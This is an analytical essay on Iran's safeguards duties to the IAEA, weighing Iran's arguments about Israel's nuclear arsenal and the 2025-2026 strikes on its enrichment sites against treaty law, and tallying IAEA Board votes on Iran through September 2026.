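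They have kept the item on the agenda, however, so they can still make speeches about it every September. Algeria requested it on their behalf in 2024, according to IAEA's *Provisional agenda* (2024), and Kuwait did so in 2025. Israel's ambassador replied in a letter, published in IAEA's *Communication received from the Resident Representative of Israel* (2025). He pointed out that the item had been there for nine years without anyone submitting a draft resolution, and said that "a growing majority" of members had rejected the earlier drafts. The number voting no did grow, but even in 2015 it was fewer than half of the 137 members that took part.

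Israel also complains of discrimination at the agency. Seats on the Board go to regional groups, and no group has admitted Israel. At the General Conference in September 2025, Edri (2025), the head of Israel's atomic energy commission, asked members to end this "long-standing discrimination" and called for equal rights for every member. In the same speech he defended Israel's attack on Iran that June and objected to any discussion of Israel's own nuclear capabilities.

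Arab governments also raise Israel's programme at the Board. L'Orient Today's *Israel's nuclear facilities should be placed under IAEA control, says Qatar* reports one such appeal. Egypt again won approval for its regional resolution at the General Conference in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *IAEA adopts Egypt-proposed resolution on monitoring nuclear facilities in Middle East* (2026). Xinhua quotes Egypt's foreign ministry as saying the resolution was meant to bring safeguards to all "nuclear facilities without exception".

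### What Israel's absence changes in law

A treaty creates no duties for a state that has not consented to it. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) contains this rule, and even states that have not ratified the Convention generally treat the rule as binding. Israel therefore does not break the NPT by staying out of it, building weapons or refusing inspectors. Iran's envoy, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, more or less conceded this in 2009. When Israel said it had violated no treaty, he replied that this "came as no surprise", since Israel was not a party to treaties such as the NPT.

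Soltanieh added that Israel had obligations as a member of the IAEA, and said that a 1981 General Conference resolution had declared Israel in violation of the agency's Statute. That resolution followed Israel's bombing of Osirak. It does not oblige Israel to open Dimona to inspectors, because the Statute does not require members to accept inspection of all their facilities.

Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, a state can sometimes suspend a treaty if another party has seriously breached it. Israel is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so Iran would do better to accuse the United States. Israel counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, and Article I forbids the United States to help it make nuclear weapons. The Non-Aligned Movement has complained that one nuclear-weapon state gives Israeli scientists access to its nuclear facilities. If Iran could show that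 this access had helped Israel build bombs, it would have evidence of a breach by a fellow party.

Such a breach might be grave enough to justify suspending the NPT. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties has a special rule for treaties under which one party's breach radically changes every other party's position, and lawyers usually give disarmament treaties as the example. But access for scientists does not prove help with weapons. Iran would also have to announce the suspension and give its reasons, and it has instead said that it has not suspended its obligations. Its safeguards agreement also remains in force as long as it is a party to the NPT.

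Iran also did not join on condition that its neighbours did. The NPT needed ratification by only the three depositaries and 40 other states to come into force. Governments could have set a stricter condition, as they did in the Treaty of Tlatelolco, the 1967 agreement that bans nuclear weapons in Latin America. That treaty was to take effect only once every eligible state in the region had ratified it, although each country could waive that requirement for itself. The NPT, drafted at about the same time, has no similar requirement. Israel had not signed the NPT when Iran ratified it in 1970, or when Iran accepted safeguards in 1974, so Israel's absence cannot count as an unforeseen change either.

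The treaty allows a party that finds its neighbour's arsenal intolerable to leave, though Iran's doing so would be dangerous for Iran and for everyone else. But a state that stays keeps the benefits of membership, including its claim to peaceful nuclear technology under Article IV, so it must also accept the duties.

### What the neglect of the 1995 resolution justifies

The best reply is that the bargain changed in 1995. Before then, an Arab government or Iran could have said that it had promised to forgo nuclear weapons for 25 years and would see what Israel did in the meantime. The states of the region gave up that leverage when they agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely. In return, they got a promise of "utmost efforts" towards a zone that would include Israel. Fathi (2026), in *NPT Review Ends Without Consensus, Leaving Nuclear Bargain More Exposed*, writes that the resolution containing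 this promise "was not a side issue" but part of the political package behind the extension.

Others besides the Arab states and Iran share this reading. In 2015 Brazil warned that neglecting the zone could call into question the commitments made in connection with the extension. The European Union said the 1995 resolution would remain valid until the parties had achieved its goals. The parties in the region have a real grievance against the United States, which sponsored that resolution, then helped put off the 2012 conference and block the 2015 document.

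However, this grievance is against the United States and the other sponsors, since the inspectors did not make the promise. The parties also extended the treaty without making the extension conditional on progress towards the zone. Iran is poorly placed to use the neglect of the resolution as an excuse. It imported undeclared uranium in 1991, four years before the resolution was adopted, and if Israel's account is right, Iran boycotted the talks meant to rescue the conference.

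Egypt has the same grievance but still lets inspectors visit its declared facilities. It has long declined to sign the Additional Protocol, arguing that it should not take on more duties while Israel accepts none under the NPT. A state may withhold what it never promised, and it can fairly give Israel's exemption as its reason. Iran could defend its refusal to ratify the Protocol in the same way, but that defence does not cover refusing the inspections it accepted in 1974.

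### Three conclusions people draw

Iranian officials repeated the non-party claim several times in the autumn of 2026. President Masoud Pezeshkian made it in a September speech to the UN General Assembly, which PressTV covered in *‘Nuclear bomb in Israel, inspectors in Iran’* (2026). Three days later, PressTV's *Disarmament without dealing with Israel’s nukes is meaningless* (2026) reported deputy foreign minister Kazem Gharibabadi's view that ignoring Israel's arsenal made global disarmament efforts futile.

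Baqaei gave the fullest version of the argument in his November reply to Grossi, who had called the idea of a double standard misleading, or perhaps the result of not knowing what the treaty requires. According to Europa Press, Baqaei answered that the agency could not use a formal distinction to avoid questions about the treaty's failure to include every state. He rejected Israel's absence from the treaty as an excuse, cited the 1995 resolution and the 2000 Review Conference, and accused the agency of staying silent about states outside the system.

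The accusation of silence is wrong. Grossi said at the same press conference that he would like Israel and every other country to join. According to the IAEA's 2025 paper, he has called on all non-parties to do so, though he can do little more than ask.

Otherwise Baqaei's argument is reasonable, and the 126 governments that supported Egypt's resolution in 2015 would accept much of it. But it supports only the conclusions that Israel should be inspected too and that the present arrangement is unfair. Neither conclusion entitles Iran to refuse access, and the agency was asking to see Iran's bombed sites when he spoke.

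The Arab states and the Non-Aligned Movement have asked for Israel to be placed under the same safeguards that its neighbours already accept. Anyone who asks for this has reason to value inspection, and cannot consistently treat safeguards as an imposition that Iran may decline.

The charge of unfairness comes closer to justifying refusal, because people sometimes think an unfair rule doesn't bind those it burdens. But to establish a right to refuse, Iran would have to show that one country's exemption releases all the others from what they signed. Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Turkey could then turn inspectors away too, and Iran would lose its assurance about them. Refusal also harms the wrong countries. When Iran keeps inspectors out, Israel gives up nothing at Dimona, while Iran's Arab neighbours, most of whom voted with it on Israel, lose the inspections they rely on to know what Iran is doing.

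## The bombed enrichment sites, June 2025 to December 2026

On 12 June 2025, the day the Board found Iran in non-compliance over the undeclared sites, Iran told the IAEA about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. The agency asked to see it immediately, and Iran agreed to a visit on 13 June. Israel attacked Iran that day, so the agency cancelled the visit, and its inspectors have never seen the plant.

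The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and the Israeli strikes went on until 24 June. Grossi's report to the Board, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 2026), lists seven damaged facilities that had held nuclear material, including the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow. Satellite images also show damage to a plant that made centrifuges, according to Rauf's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (2025). The agency stopped inspecting when the strikes began, and by the end of June it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety.

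On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Grossi answered that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances, but he proposed a way to restart cooperation. Iran would send a special report on its enriched uranium and new design information for the damaged plants. The agency would give advance notice of visits to undamaged plants, and the two sides would negotiate how to inspect the damaged ones. Inspectors returned to the Bushehr power reactor at the end of August.

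Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an arrangement in Cairo on 9 September. The text is confidential, but the IAEA (2025) published Grossi's description of it. The arrangement covered every facility in Iran and required Iran to report on the bombed ones, including the nuclear material in them. Iran would first follow the internal procedures in its new law, and then inspections would take place. The arrangement did not change either side's rights or duties under the safeguards agreement.

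### Sanctions, a cancelled arrangement and a second war

Meanwhile, in August 2025, Britain, France and Germany invoked "snapback", a mechanism in the 2015 deal for restoring the UN sanctions it had lifted, according to the Congressional Research Service. The old Security Council resolutions return after 30 days unless the Council votes to keep them lifted, so Russia and China could not veto their return. The UN's *10,001st Meeting* records that only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to keep the sanctions off, with nine members against and two abstaining.

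The resolutions have applied again since 28 September 2025. They require Iran to suspend enrichment and give the agency the access it needs to verify the suspension. Iran says their return is null and void.

*IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that Iran announced the Cairo arrangement was also void, but did not formally notify the agency. Iran continued to let inspectors into undamaged sites in Tehran and at Bushehr, where they made ten visits in October and November, but it did not send the report on the bombed sites.

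On 20 November the Board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, to demand that Iran cooperate fully and provide information about its enriched uranium. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Britain's ambassador, Corinne Kitsell, said the resolution required "no more than what Iran is already legally obligated to provide". The Iranian Foreign Ministry (2025) called the resolution "illegal and unjustified", and Iran formally terminated the Cairo arrangement the same day. Araghchi said the vote had disrupted cooperation with the agency.

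By late February 2026, inspectors had been at least once to every undamaged facility that held nuclear material, but to none of the damaged ones. Grossi attended talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva on 17 and 26 February, and technical discussions were due to follow in Vienna the next week. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the agency stopped its inspections for the second time. In March and April Iran reported strikes on Natanz, on a heavy-water plant and on the Bushehr site, where satellite images showed damage to a structure about 350 metres from the reactor.

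A ceasefire began in April, and inspectors returned to Bushehr from 1 to 3 June. On 10 June the Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to demand complete information on Iran's nuclear material and all the access needed to verify it. The same three countries voted against the demand. American forces had bombed Iran early that morning, according to AP's *IAEA board demands Iran report uranium stocks, grant inspectors access to facilities* (2026).

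A week later Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum to end the war. Vice President JD Vance announced on 22 June that Iran would let inspectors return, but Baqaei said the next day that Iran had no plans for them to inspect the bombed facilities, according to Naharnet's *Iran says UN watchdog will not be allowed to inspect* (2026). Fighting resumed in July.

### The report to the Security Council

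On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, which it had last done in 2006. Russia, China and Niger again opposed the referral. The Board had put it off at five meetings in a row, starting in June 2025, as the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) recounts.

Baqaei told Iranian television that the report had no basis "because Iran has not been in non-compliance", and that the supposed violations had resulted from the attacks, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). But the Board made its finding the day before the first strike, based on questions Iran had failed to answer since 2019. In June 2026 the Board only referred back to that finding. Baqaei would have a better case if the finding dated from that month, as Davenport and Rostampour (2026) write in *Arms Control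 Today*.

The attacks might still explain why Iran did not fix these problems afterwards. The Vienna research centre VCDNP (2026) considers it impossible to judge with confidence whether Iran had meant to improve its cooperation. But Iran could have answered the questions about the undeclared sites without letting anyone into Natanz or Fordow, and Grossi reported in both February and June 2026 that Iran had not engaged with those questions.

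Baqaei also objected to calling the vote a consensus. He was right, since 11 of the Board's 35 members opposed the resolution or abstained. The report to the UN Security Council does not itself impose new sanctions. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, considered Council action unlikely because Russia and China can veto it.

### What inspectors cannot verify

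The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent when the attacks began. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of it. The stock contained up to about 265 kilograms (440.9 × 0.6) of uranium-235, the isotope that fissions easily, and the IAEA uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as its measure for one bomb. The stock would be enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further, to the roughly 90 per cent that weapons designers prefer.

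Most of this uranium probably survived. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* attributes that view to the agency and Western governments. According to Murphy, the agency believes more than 200 kilograms remain at one site. Diplomats say much of the uranium was in tunnels at Isfahan. In February 2026 the agency saw regular vehicle traffic at the tunnel entrance in commercial satellite images and asked for an inspection. Iran replied that the tunnels were the target of "illegal military attacks".

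The agency aims to detect the diversion of a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month. By the end of July 2025, its check of the stock was overdue.

The agency knows even less about the fourth enrichment plant. It does not know exactly where the plant is, whether it contains nuclear material or whether it is running. Iran said in February 2026 that this plant had also been attacked. According to the UK Government, the agency offered to examine the design information in Tehran instead of at the plant, but by September Iran had not let it do so or told it where the plant was. Eslami has said that Iran builds underground to protect its plants from attack, not to hide them from inspectors (Benari, 2026, *Iran demands IAEA condemn US and Israeli strikes before inspections*). That is believable after two bombing campaigns, but Iran could build a plant underground and still tell the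 agency where it is.

None of this proves that Iran has taken uranium for a weapon. In a note to other governments, Iran said that after two decades of inspections the agency had never reported the diversion of "even ONE gram". But since June 2025 the agency has been unable to tell whether any of the uranium at the bombed sites has been diverted.

### Iran's reasons for refusing

Iran wrote that note, *Key Arguments and Counterarguments Concerning the U.S.-E3 Proposed Draft Resolution* (2026), as a "non-paper", an unofficial diplomatic document, for the Board meeting in June. Iran makes the attack claim most fully in this note and in a speech that its ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, gave before the November 2025 vote.

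Najafi (2025), in *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*, pointed out that the agency, not Iran, had stopped the inspections. He said that nobody had ever attacked safeguarded facilities containing nuclear material in this way, so there was no precedent for inspecting them afterwards. He added that the damaged buildings were probably contaminated inside. The attackers were openly threatening to come back, he said, so sending even Iranian technicians there was neither safe nor feasible. He said all this had made normal verification "legally impossible and materially impracticable".

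The non-paper adds that Iran had warned of further attacks after June 2025, and that some Western governments had dismissed the warning as a pretext. The attackers did strike again, and Iran counts at least 17 waves of attacks between 13 June 2025 and 4 April 2026. On 7 June 2026, three days before the Board voted, Donald Trump said of Iran's nuclear material that "we'll take it out and destroy it".

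Behrouz Kamalvandi, the spokesman for Iran's atomic energy organisation, has also argued that inspection results could help an attacker. In remarks reproduced by Soldier of the Pen (2025), he said that for a country under attack, letting inspectors into damaged sites "could mean handing sensitive information to its enemies". An inspector's report might show which rooms had survived and what was in them. Another official interview, in Iran Daily, treats undamaged sites differently, on the grounds that an enemy could not misuse information about them.

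Iranian officials also object that the agency and members of its Board have stayed silent about the attackers. Press TV (2025) reported that Eslami, speaking at the agency's General Conference in September 2025, called the agency's failure to condemn the strikes a "disgraceful stain". In June 2026, according to Dawn, Gharibabadi said the agency cannot overlook the attackers' responsibility and then expect Iran to bear the consequences. Najafi asked why Board members had said nothing when the United States, one of the NPT's depositaries, bombed safeguarded facilities.

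The non-paper also complains of unequal treatment. It says that a fifth of the agency's verification work took place in Iran, which has 3 per cent of the world's nuclear facilities. Iran was inspected heavily, but mostly because of what it was doing. A country that stockpiles uranium close to weapons grade needs more visits than one with a few power reactors.

### Whether inspection was impossible

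International law excuses a state from keeping a promise when events beyond its control make that impossible. The UN's International Law Commission set out this rule, called force majeure, in 2001. The state must show that performance was "materially impossible", not just harder or more dangerous, and the duty returns once the obstacle has gone. In 2025 Najafi used the phrase "materially impracticable", which did not meet that standard. By September 2026 he was saying "materially impossible", according to Davenport and Rostampour.

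Iran's excuse was clearly good during the bombing, and the agency's own withdrawal supports it. Iran's earlier conduct had worried the attackers, but the excuse still held because they chose to attack. SIPRI argues that the June 2025 strikes had no legal basis.

The excuse is much weaker for the eight months between the two rounds of attacks. In Cairo, Iran agreed to report on the bombed sites and accepted that inspections would follow, so it must have thought both were possible. It ended the arrangement because the Board passed a resolution, not because the sites had become more dangerous.

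Two claims in Najafi's speech are also hard to reconcile. He said that Iran's first priority at the damaged sites was safety and environmental work, but also that technicians could not go there. In February 2026 the agency reported signs of activity at Natanz and Fordow in satellite images. It could not tell what the activity was, but people were evidently able to work there.

Bushehr also poses a problem for Iran's argument. In June 2026 Iran let inspectors into the site, where it had reported an attack as recently as April, and the non-paper cites the visit as evidence of cooperation. A working reactor is much easier to inspect than a collapsed enrichment hall, but the visit shows that a site can be inspected despite an earlier attack and a continuing threat.

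The danger increased again after the ceasefire broke down. In the week of the September vote, American forces destroyed five Iranian oil tankers and Iran struck American targets in Jordan (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Najafi had a reasonable case for postponing a visit that week. But Iran had not allowed inspections at any declared facility since June, even the undamaged ones it had previously said were not a problem.

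Iran has also not made clear when it thinks its excuse would end. In the non-paper, it said nobody could expect normal inspections until the "full and permanent termination of all attacks and threats". No government can guarantee that, and Israel and Iran have threatened each other for decades. By this standard, Iran's duty to accept inspections might never return.

### Precedents and procedures

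Najafi was nearly right about precedent. In January 1991, during the Gulf War, American-led forces bombed Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre, which held highly enriched reactor fuel under safeguards. IAEA inspectors were checking the fuel there by May, but Iraq had lost the war and accepted inspection as a condition of the ceasefire. The agency has also kept staff at the Zaporizhzhia power plant in Ukraine since 2022, with fighting nearby, but Ukraine wanted them there. Neither case gives the agency a ready-made method for examining several bombed enrichment plants in a country that expects to be bombed again.

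Kamalvandi concludes that the rules need rewriting because the safeguards agreement was written for "normal conditions, not wartime situations", as he told IRNA in remarks quoted in Iran Daily's *IAEA Safeguards Agreement fails to address post-war conditions*. But a war does not automatically suspend a treaty, and this one already provides for emergencies. Besides the provision for "unusual circumstances", Soldier of the Pen cites paragraphs 20 and 21, which require the two sides to consult about any question of how to apply the agreement and allow Iran to ask the Board to consider such a question. Iran may also propose an amendment, but the present text binds it in the meantime.

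The security problem is real and is the strongest part of Iran's case. According to the IAEA, Grossi wrote to Iran on 3 February 2026 that its cooperation could not depend on the removal of "perceived threats". He was right about the law, but Iran had judged the danger correctly, as the United States and Israel attacked less than four weeks later.

Iran alleges that agency staff have leaked information, but the risk of targeting would be serious even without leaks. In November 2025 the Board instructed Grossi to include the "locations, quantities, chemical forms, and enrichment levels" of Iran's uranium in his reports, and to send those reports to the Security Council as well. The United States sits on both bodies, so Iran would have been giving the location of its uranium to a government that had just bombed Iran and later threatened to destroy the uranium too.

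Western governments reply that safeguards cannot be suspended and that nothing now prevents a visit. In September 2026 Britain, France, Germany and the United States said, citing the agency, that there was "no current technical or nuclear safety reason" to keep inspectors out of the damaged facilities. The EU (2026) made the same point and added that the agency could resume work at short notice. This is a good answer to Najafi's points about contamination and the state of the buildings, but it does not address the possibility of another air strike. The United States could have addressed that risk, for example by promising not to strike a site while inspectors were there, but the joint statement contained no such offer.

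Iran is therefore entitled to ask for special procedures. The two sides could agree on dates and routes in advance, as in other kinds of managed access, and the agency could report totals to governments without naming tunnels or rooms. Iran had already obtained an agreement on procedures in Cairo, but gave it up. In early 2026, when Grossi offered new talks on access to the damaged sites, he said Iran had not told him whether it was willing to start.

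### The suspension law and the missing condemnation

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may not use its domestic law to justify breaking a treaty, so Iran cannot rely on its own parliament's law. Otherwise any government could release itself from a treaty by passing a bill. Iran can use the law to determine which office in Tehran approves an inspection visit, but not to remove its duty to allow one. Grossi somewhat blurred this point in September 2025 when he called Iran's new law and its safeguards duties "equally important parameters". He was trying to win support for a compromise, and in the same speech he said that the duties had not changed.

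The demand for a condemnation has no basis in the safeguards agreement either, and Iranian officials exaggerate the agency's silence. On 13 June 2025, the first day of the strikes, Grossi reminded the Board that General Conference resolutions treat any armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities as a violation of the UN Charter, international law and the agency's Statute. He said that such facilities must never be attacked. He did not say that Israel had broken this rule, and Gharibabadi is right that his statement was not a condemnation.

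Tehran also faulted Grossi for not taking "preventive and deterrent measures" against the attacks, according to *Implications of Strikes on Iran’s Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility*, by the British defence think tank RUSI. RUSI responded that Iran was either overestimating the agency's powers or deliberately misrepresenting them. Grossi's inspectors and his seat at meetings could not have stopped the air strikes.

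Iran has a better complaint against the Board. In March 2022 the Board deplored Russia's invasion of Ukraine and its seizure of Ukrainian nuclear sites. The Board's resolution of 10 June 2026, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 2026), does not mention the attacks on Iran, and one of its sponsors had taken part in them. VCDNP observes that many leaders, especially in the West, have avoided condemning the attacks unequivocally, and it predicted accusations of double standards. Those accusations are justified. When the Board's response to an attack on nuclear sites depends on who carried it out, Iran can more easily describe inspection as a tool of its enemies.

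This unfairness does not cancel the duty to accept inspectors. A state may sometimes respond to an illegal act by suspending obligations it owes the wrongdoer, but Iran owes its safeguards obligations to the agency, which did not bomb it. Eslami's condition that inspections wait for a condemnation would also reward the attackers. The United States and its allies have enough influence to keep the Board from condemning an American strike. Under that condition, a powerful state could stop inspections in another country by bombing it and then blocking the resolution.

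### The missing accounts

Iran's weakest position is its refusal to say what has happened to its uranium. Article 68 of the safeguards agreement requires a report "without delay", and Iran promised one again in Cairo. Officials can write it in Tehran without inspectors entering a tunnel, so contamination and falling masonry don't prevent Iran from reporting. If Iran cannot tell how much uranium lies under the rubble, it can say so in the report.

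In a post quoted by Dawn, Gharibabadi says that others cannot bomb safeguarded facilities and then use the resulting "ambiguity" against Iran. He has a fair point, because the attackers caused much of the uncertainty. But Iran has prolonged it by withholding information that only Iran has.

The risk of another strike is a reason to be careful with exact locations, but it does not justify withholding everything else. Iran could give the agency the quantities and chemical forms, and say which containers it had moved, lost or been unable to reach. It could then negotiate over how to disclose where the rest was, and ask the Board to drop the word "locations" from what Grossi sends to New York. For the fourth plant, Iran could likewise show inspectors the most sensitive design documents without handing them over.

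Iran's conditions have also kept changing. In February 2026 it wanted an end to the threats. In August Eslami wanted an approved protocol for inspecting sites in wartime, according to Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026). Davenport and Rostampour report that on 24 September President Pezeshkian told Fox News that "we are willing to submit ourselves to verification", but only as part of a diplomatic agreement. On 29 November Eslami asked for the condemnation. Inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites by then.

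Iran's request for a protocol is consistent with its claim that inspection is dangerous. But Iran has offered inspection as part of a deal with Washington, and an agreement on sanctions would not make a damaged building safer to enter. The offer suggests that Iran is also withholding access and information as bargaining leverage. Iran may fairly bargain over the Additional Protocol, but it already owes the agency an account of its uranium.

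## How far non-aligned states were persuaded

Iran's argument has won it plenty of sympathy from non-aligned governments but very few votes. The table covers the IAEA Board of Governors' votes on Iran between 2005 and 2026. It leaves out consensus decisions, such as the one that closed the Parchin investigation in 2015.

| Date | Main issue | For | Against | Abstained | Non-Aligned members against |
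| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2005 | Non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 | Venezuela |
| February 2006 | Report to Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 | Cuba, Syria, Venezuela |
| November 2009 | New plant at Fordow | 25 | 3 | 6 | Cuba, Malaysia, Venezuela |
| November 2011 | Suspected weapons work | 32 | 2 | 1 | Cuba, Ecuador |
| September 2012 | Suspected weapons work | 31 | 1 | 3 | Cuba |
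| June 2020 | Undeclared sites | 25 | 2 | 7 | None |
| June 2022 | Undeclared sites | 30 | 2 | 3 | None |
| November 2022 | Undeclared sites | 26 | 2 | 5 | None |
| June 2024 | Undeclared sites | 20 | 2 | 12 | None |
| November 2024 | Undeclared sites | 19 | 3 | 12 | Burkina Faso |
| June 2025 | Non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 | Burkina Faso |
| November 2025 | Uranium stock and bombed sites | 19 | 3 | 12 | Niger |
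| June 2026 | Uranium stock and bombed sites | 21 | 3 | 10 | Niger |
| September 2026 | Report to Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 | Niger |

No resolution drew more than three votes against, and since 2020 Russia and China have both voted against every one. Only seven non-aligned governments voted against any of them. Abstentions varied much more, from one in November 2011 to 12 in four of the votes.

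The strength of Iran's legal case explains some of that variation. In 2005 the Board was asking for more than Iran owed, and 12 members abstained. In 2011 and 2012 Iran was refusing to answer questions about suspected weapons work, and hardly any members abstained. But support fell by a third between the resolutions of June 2022 and June 2024, although both concerned the undeclared sites. By June 2024 Iran had settled the agency's questions about one of the sites, but its explanations for the others had not become more convincing.

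Changes in the Board's membership cannot fully explain the shift, because Egypt and South Africa both voted yes in June 2022 and abstained in June 2025. The 2025 resolution found Iran in non-compliance, which could send the case to the Security Council, so they may have objected to the consequences more than to the facts. The war in Gaza, which began between the two votes, probably also made some governments less willing to vote with Israel's allies.

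### Three votes by the same 35 states

The votes of November 2025, June 2026 and September 2026 are easier to compare because the Board's membership did not change. All three fell within one term, which ran from the end of the 2025 General Conference to the end of the 2026 one, according to IAEA's *Election of Members of the Board of Governors* (2025). From each vote to the next, support rose by two and abstentions fell by two. Russia, China and Niger voted no every time, and one member did not vote. The non-voter in June 2026 was Venezuela, according to Iran Daily's *Iran vows to protect own rights against ‘flawed’ IAEA resolution*. The non-voter in September was again a member behind on its dues, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026), and was almost certainly Venezuela. A net four states therefore moved from abstaining to voting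 yes.

The Board votes behind closed doors, but most of the September roll call can be reconstructed. The IAEA (2025) published the list of members, the UK government named all 17 sponsors, and Xinhua named five of the eight abstainers.

| Position in September 2026 | Non-Aligned members | Others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sponsors | Chile, Peru | Argentina, Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Portugal, Romania, United States |
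| Six voted yes, three abstained | Colombia, Ghana, Jordan, Morocco, Pakistan, Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Togo | Georgia |
| Named as abstaining | Egypt, India, South Africa, Thailand | Brazil |
| Against | Niger | China, Russia |
| Probably did not vote | Venezuela | None |

Seven or eight of the 15 non-aligned members that voted must therefore have supported reporting Iran to the Security Council, depending on what Georgia did. The 15 sponsors from outside the Movement had probably already voted yes in November 2025. If so, only three or four non-aligned members joined them then, non-aligned support for the resolutions roughly doubled in ten months, and at least three of the four additional votes came from the Movement.

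The states that moved are harder to identify. Colombia, Georgia and Morocco had voted yes in June 2025 and probably did so again in November. If so, the states most likely to have moved are Chile, Ghana, Jordan, Peru, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Togo, while Pakistan is less likely. Besides voting yes, Chile and Peru put their names to the text.

Iran had given non-aligned states reasons to change their position by allowing no inspections since June and leaving old questions about undeclared sites unanswered. The sponsors also made the September resolution easy for governments to support without taking a view on the bombing. They told the Board that it served "one narrow purpose", to carry out a reporting duty in the IAEA's Statute, and that it would not prevent a diplomatic settlement.

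Other reasons had little to do with inspections. Iran struck American targets in Jordan in the week of the vote, and Jordan sat on the Board. Saudi Arabia was also on the Board, and Gulf Arab and Iranian delegates had been exchanging sharp replies at the UN that spring. Some governments may also have given in to American pressure, as India seems to have done in 2005. The four extra votes therefore don't prove that anyone had studied Iran's reasoning and rejected it.

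The Board's votes do show that the attack claim was not winning members over. It should have been most persuasive in this period, since the United States had bombed safeguarded sites in two wars and was sponsoring the resolutions. Yet support for the resolutions was the same in November 2025 as on the day before the June 2025 strikes began, and it rose after the second war broke out.

### Posts and statements

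Iran won more support on matters other than whether it should admit inspectors. In September 2025 it became one of eight vice-presidents of the IAEA's General Conference, as the nominee of the Middle East and South Asia group. The American delegate objected, according to *Iran elected as vice-chair of IAEA General Conference in Vienna* (2025), by Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna. In April 2026 the Non-Aligned Movement nominated Iran as a vice-president of the NPT Review Conference. The post was one of 35, all largely ceremonial, and the United States led a long protest on the opening day, according to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026).

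Six days after the Board's September vote, the General Conference elected Iran to its General Committee, which reviews the agenda, the timetable and delegates' credentials. Iran's mission in Vienna said that members had elected Iran despite American obstruction, according to Sputnik's *Iran Wins IAEA Committee Seat Despite US Effort to Block It* (2026). Kamalvandi called the election a heavy defeat for Washington.

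HispanTV, an Iranian state outlet, reports in *Otro revés para Washington* (2026) that Najafi put Iran's total at 44 votes, but it gives no count of votes against. That is about a quarter of the agency's 180 or so members, which was enough to win the seat but doesn't show that most members supported Iran. Governments also have a reason to protect such nominations, since they will want their own candidates accepted when their turn comes. Sputnik says that the United States had just pressed Austria to keep Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear programme, out of the conference, which may have annoyed delegates who had no strong opinion about uranium.

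Statements about the attacks are better evidence, since they concern one of Iran's actual complaints. On 12 September 2026, Press TV's *BRICS voices concern over attacks on IAEA-safeguarded nuclear facilities in Iran* (2026) reported a statement from BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Iran, Russia, China, Brazil, Egypt, India and South Africa. The last four had abstained three days earlier in the vote on reporting Iran to the Security Council. They were evidently willing to express concern about the bombing, but not to vote against the demand for inspections.

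Less than a week later, 15 countries including Iran, Russia and China declared that nobody should attack or threaten safeguarded nuclear facilities under any circumstances, according to Press TV's *15 nations reject attacks, threats against safeguarded nuclear facilities* (2026). In June 2024, seven governments had joined Iran in condemning a draft Board resolution, according to USIP. The later statement's demand was much easier to accept, but still only a small fraction of the roughly 120 non-aligned states joined it.

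Iran had sought something stronger in 2025, when it submitted a draft resolution to the General Conference that would have prohibited attacks on nuclear facilities and condemned the June strikes. Its co-sponsors included China, Russia, Cuba and Venezuela. Iran withdrew the draft before a vote and said it was deferring action for a year "at the request of several member states", according to Iran International's *Iran withdraws resolution on nuclear site attacks at IAEA* (2025).

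Howard Solomon, an American envoy in Vienna, said that members would have "overwhelmingly defeated" Iran's resolution to ban attacks on nuclear sites, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. The Manila Bulletin article that quotes him, *Iran withdraws resolution banning attacks on nuclear sites following US pressure* (2025), attributes the withdrawal to American pressure in its headline. Both explanations could be true. If Washington had pressed enough governments, Iran could have expected to lose a vote on a principle that most of them accept. The episode is better evidence of how hard it is to oppose the United States in public than of what governments thought of the strikes.

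### The paragraph on Iran at the 2026 Review Conference

Iran had a different sort of influence at the Review Conference, because the consensus rule lets any single government block a final document. Delegates met in New York from late April until 22 May 2026 under Do Hung Viet, Vietnam's ambassador to the UN. He tried to make agreement easier by circulating a short draft early and cutting it further in each round.

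Viet's earlier drafts discussed Iran at length, including the agency's findings of non-compliance and the undeclared material, as well as the attacks on Iran's facilities, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). By midnight before the last day, he had replaced all this with one paragraph in square brackets, which mark wording that delegates have not agreed.

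*The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) reproduces the paragraph, which expressed serious concern about unresolved non-compliance, without saying whose, and called for a prompt return to compliance. It then emphasised that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The American delegation insisted on naming Iran. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that Iran refused to accept this and objected that an earlier condemnation of the American and Israeli attacks had disappeared.

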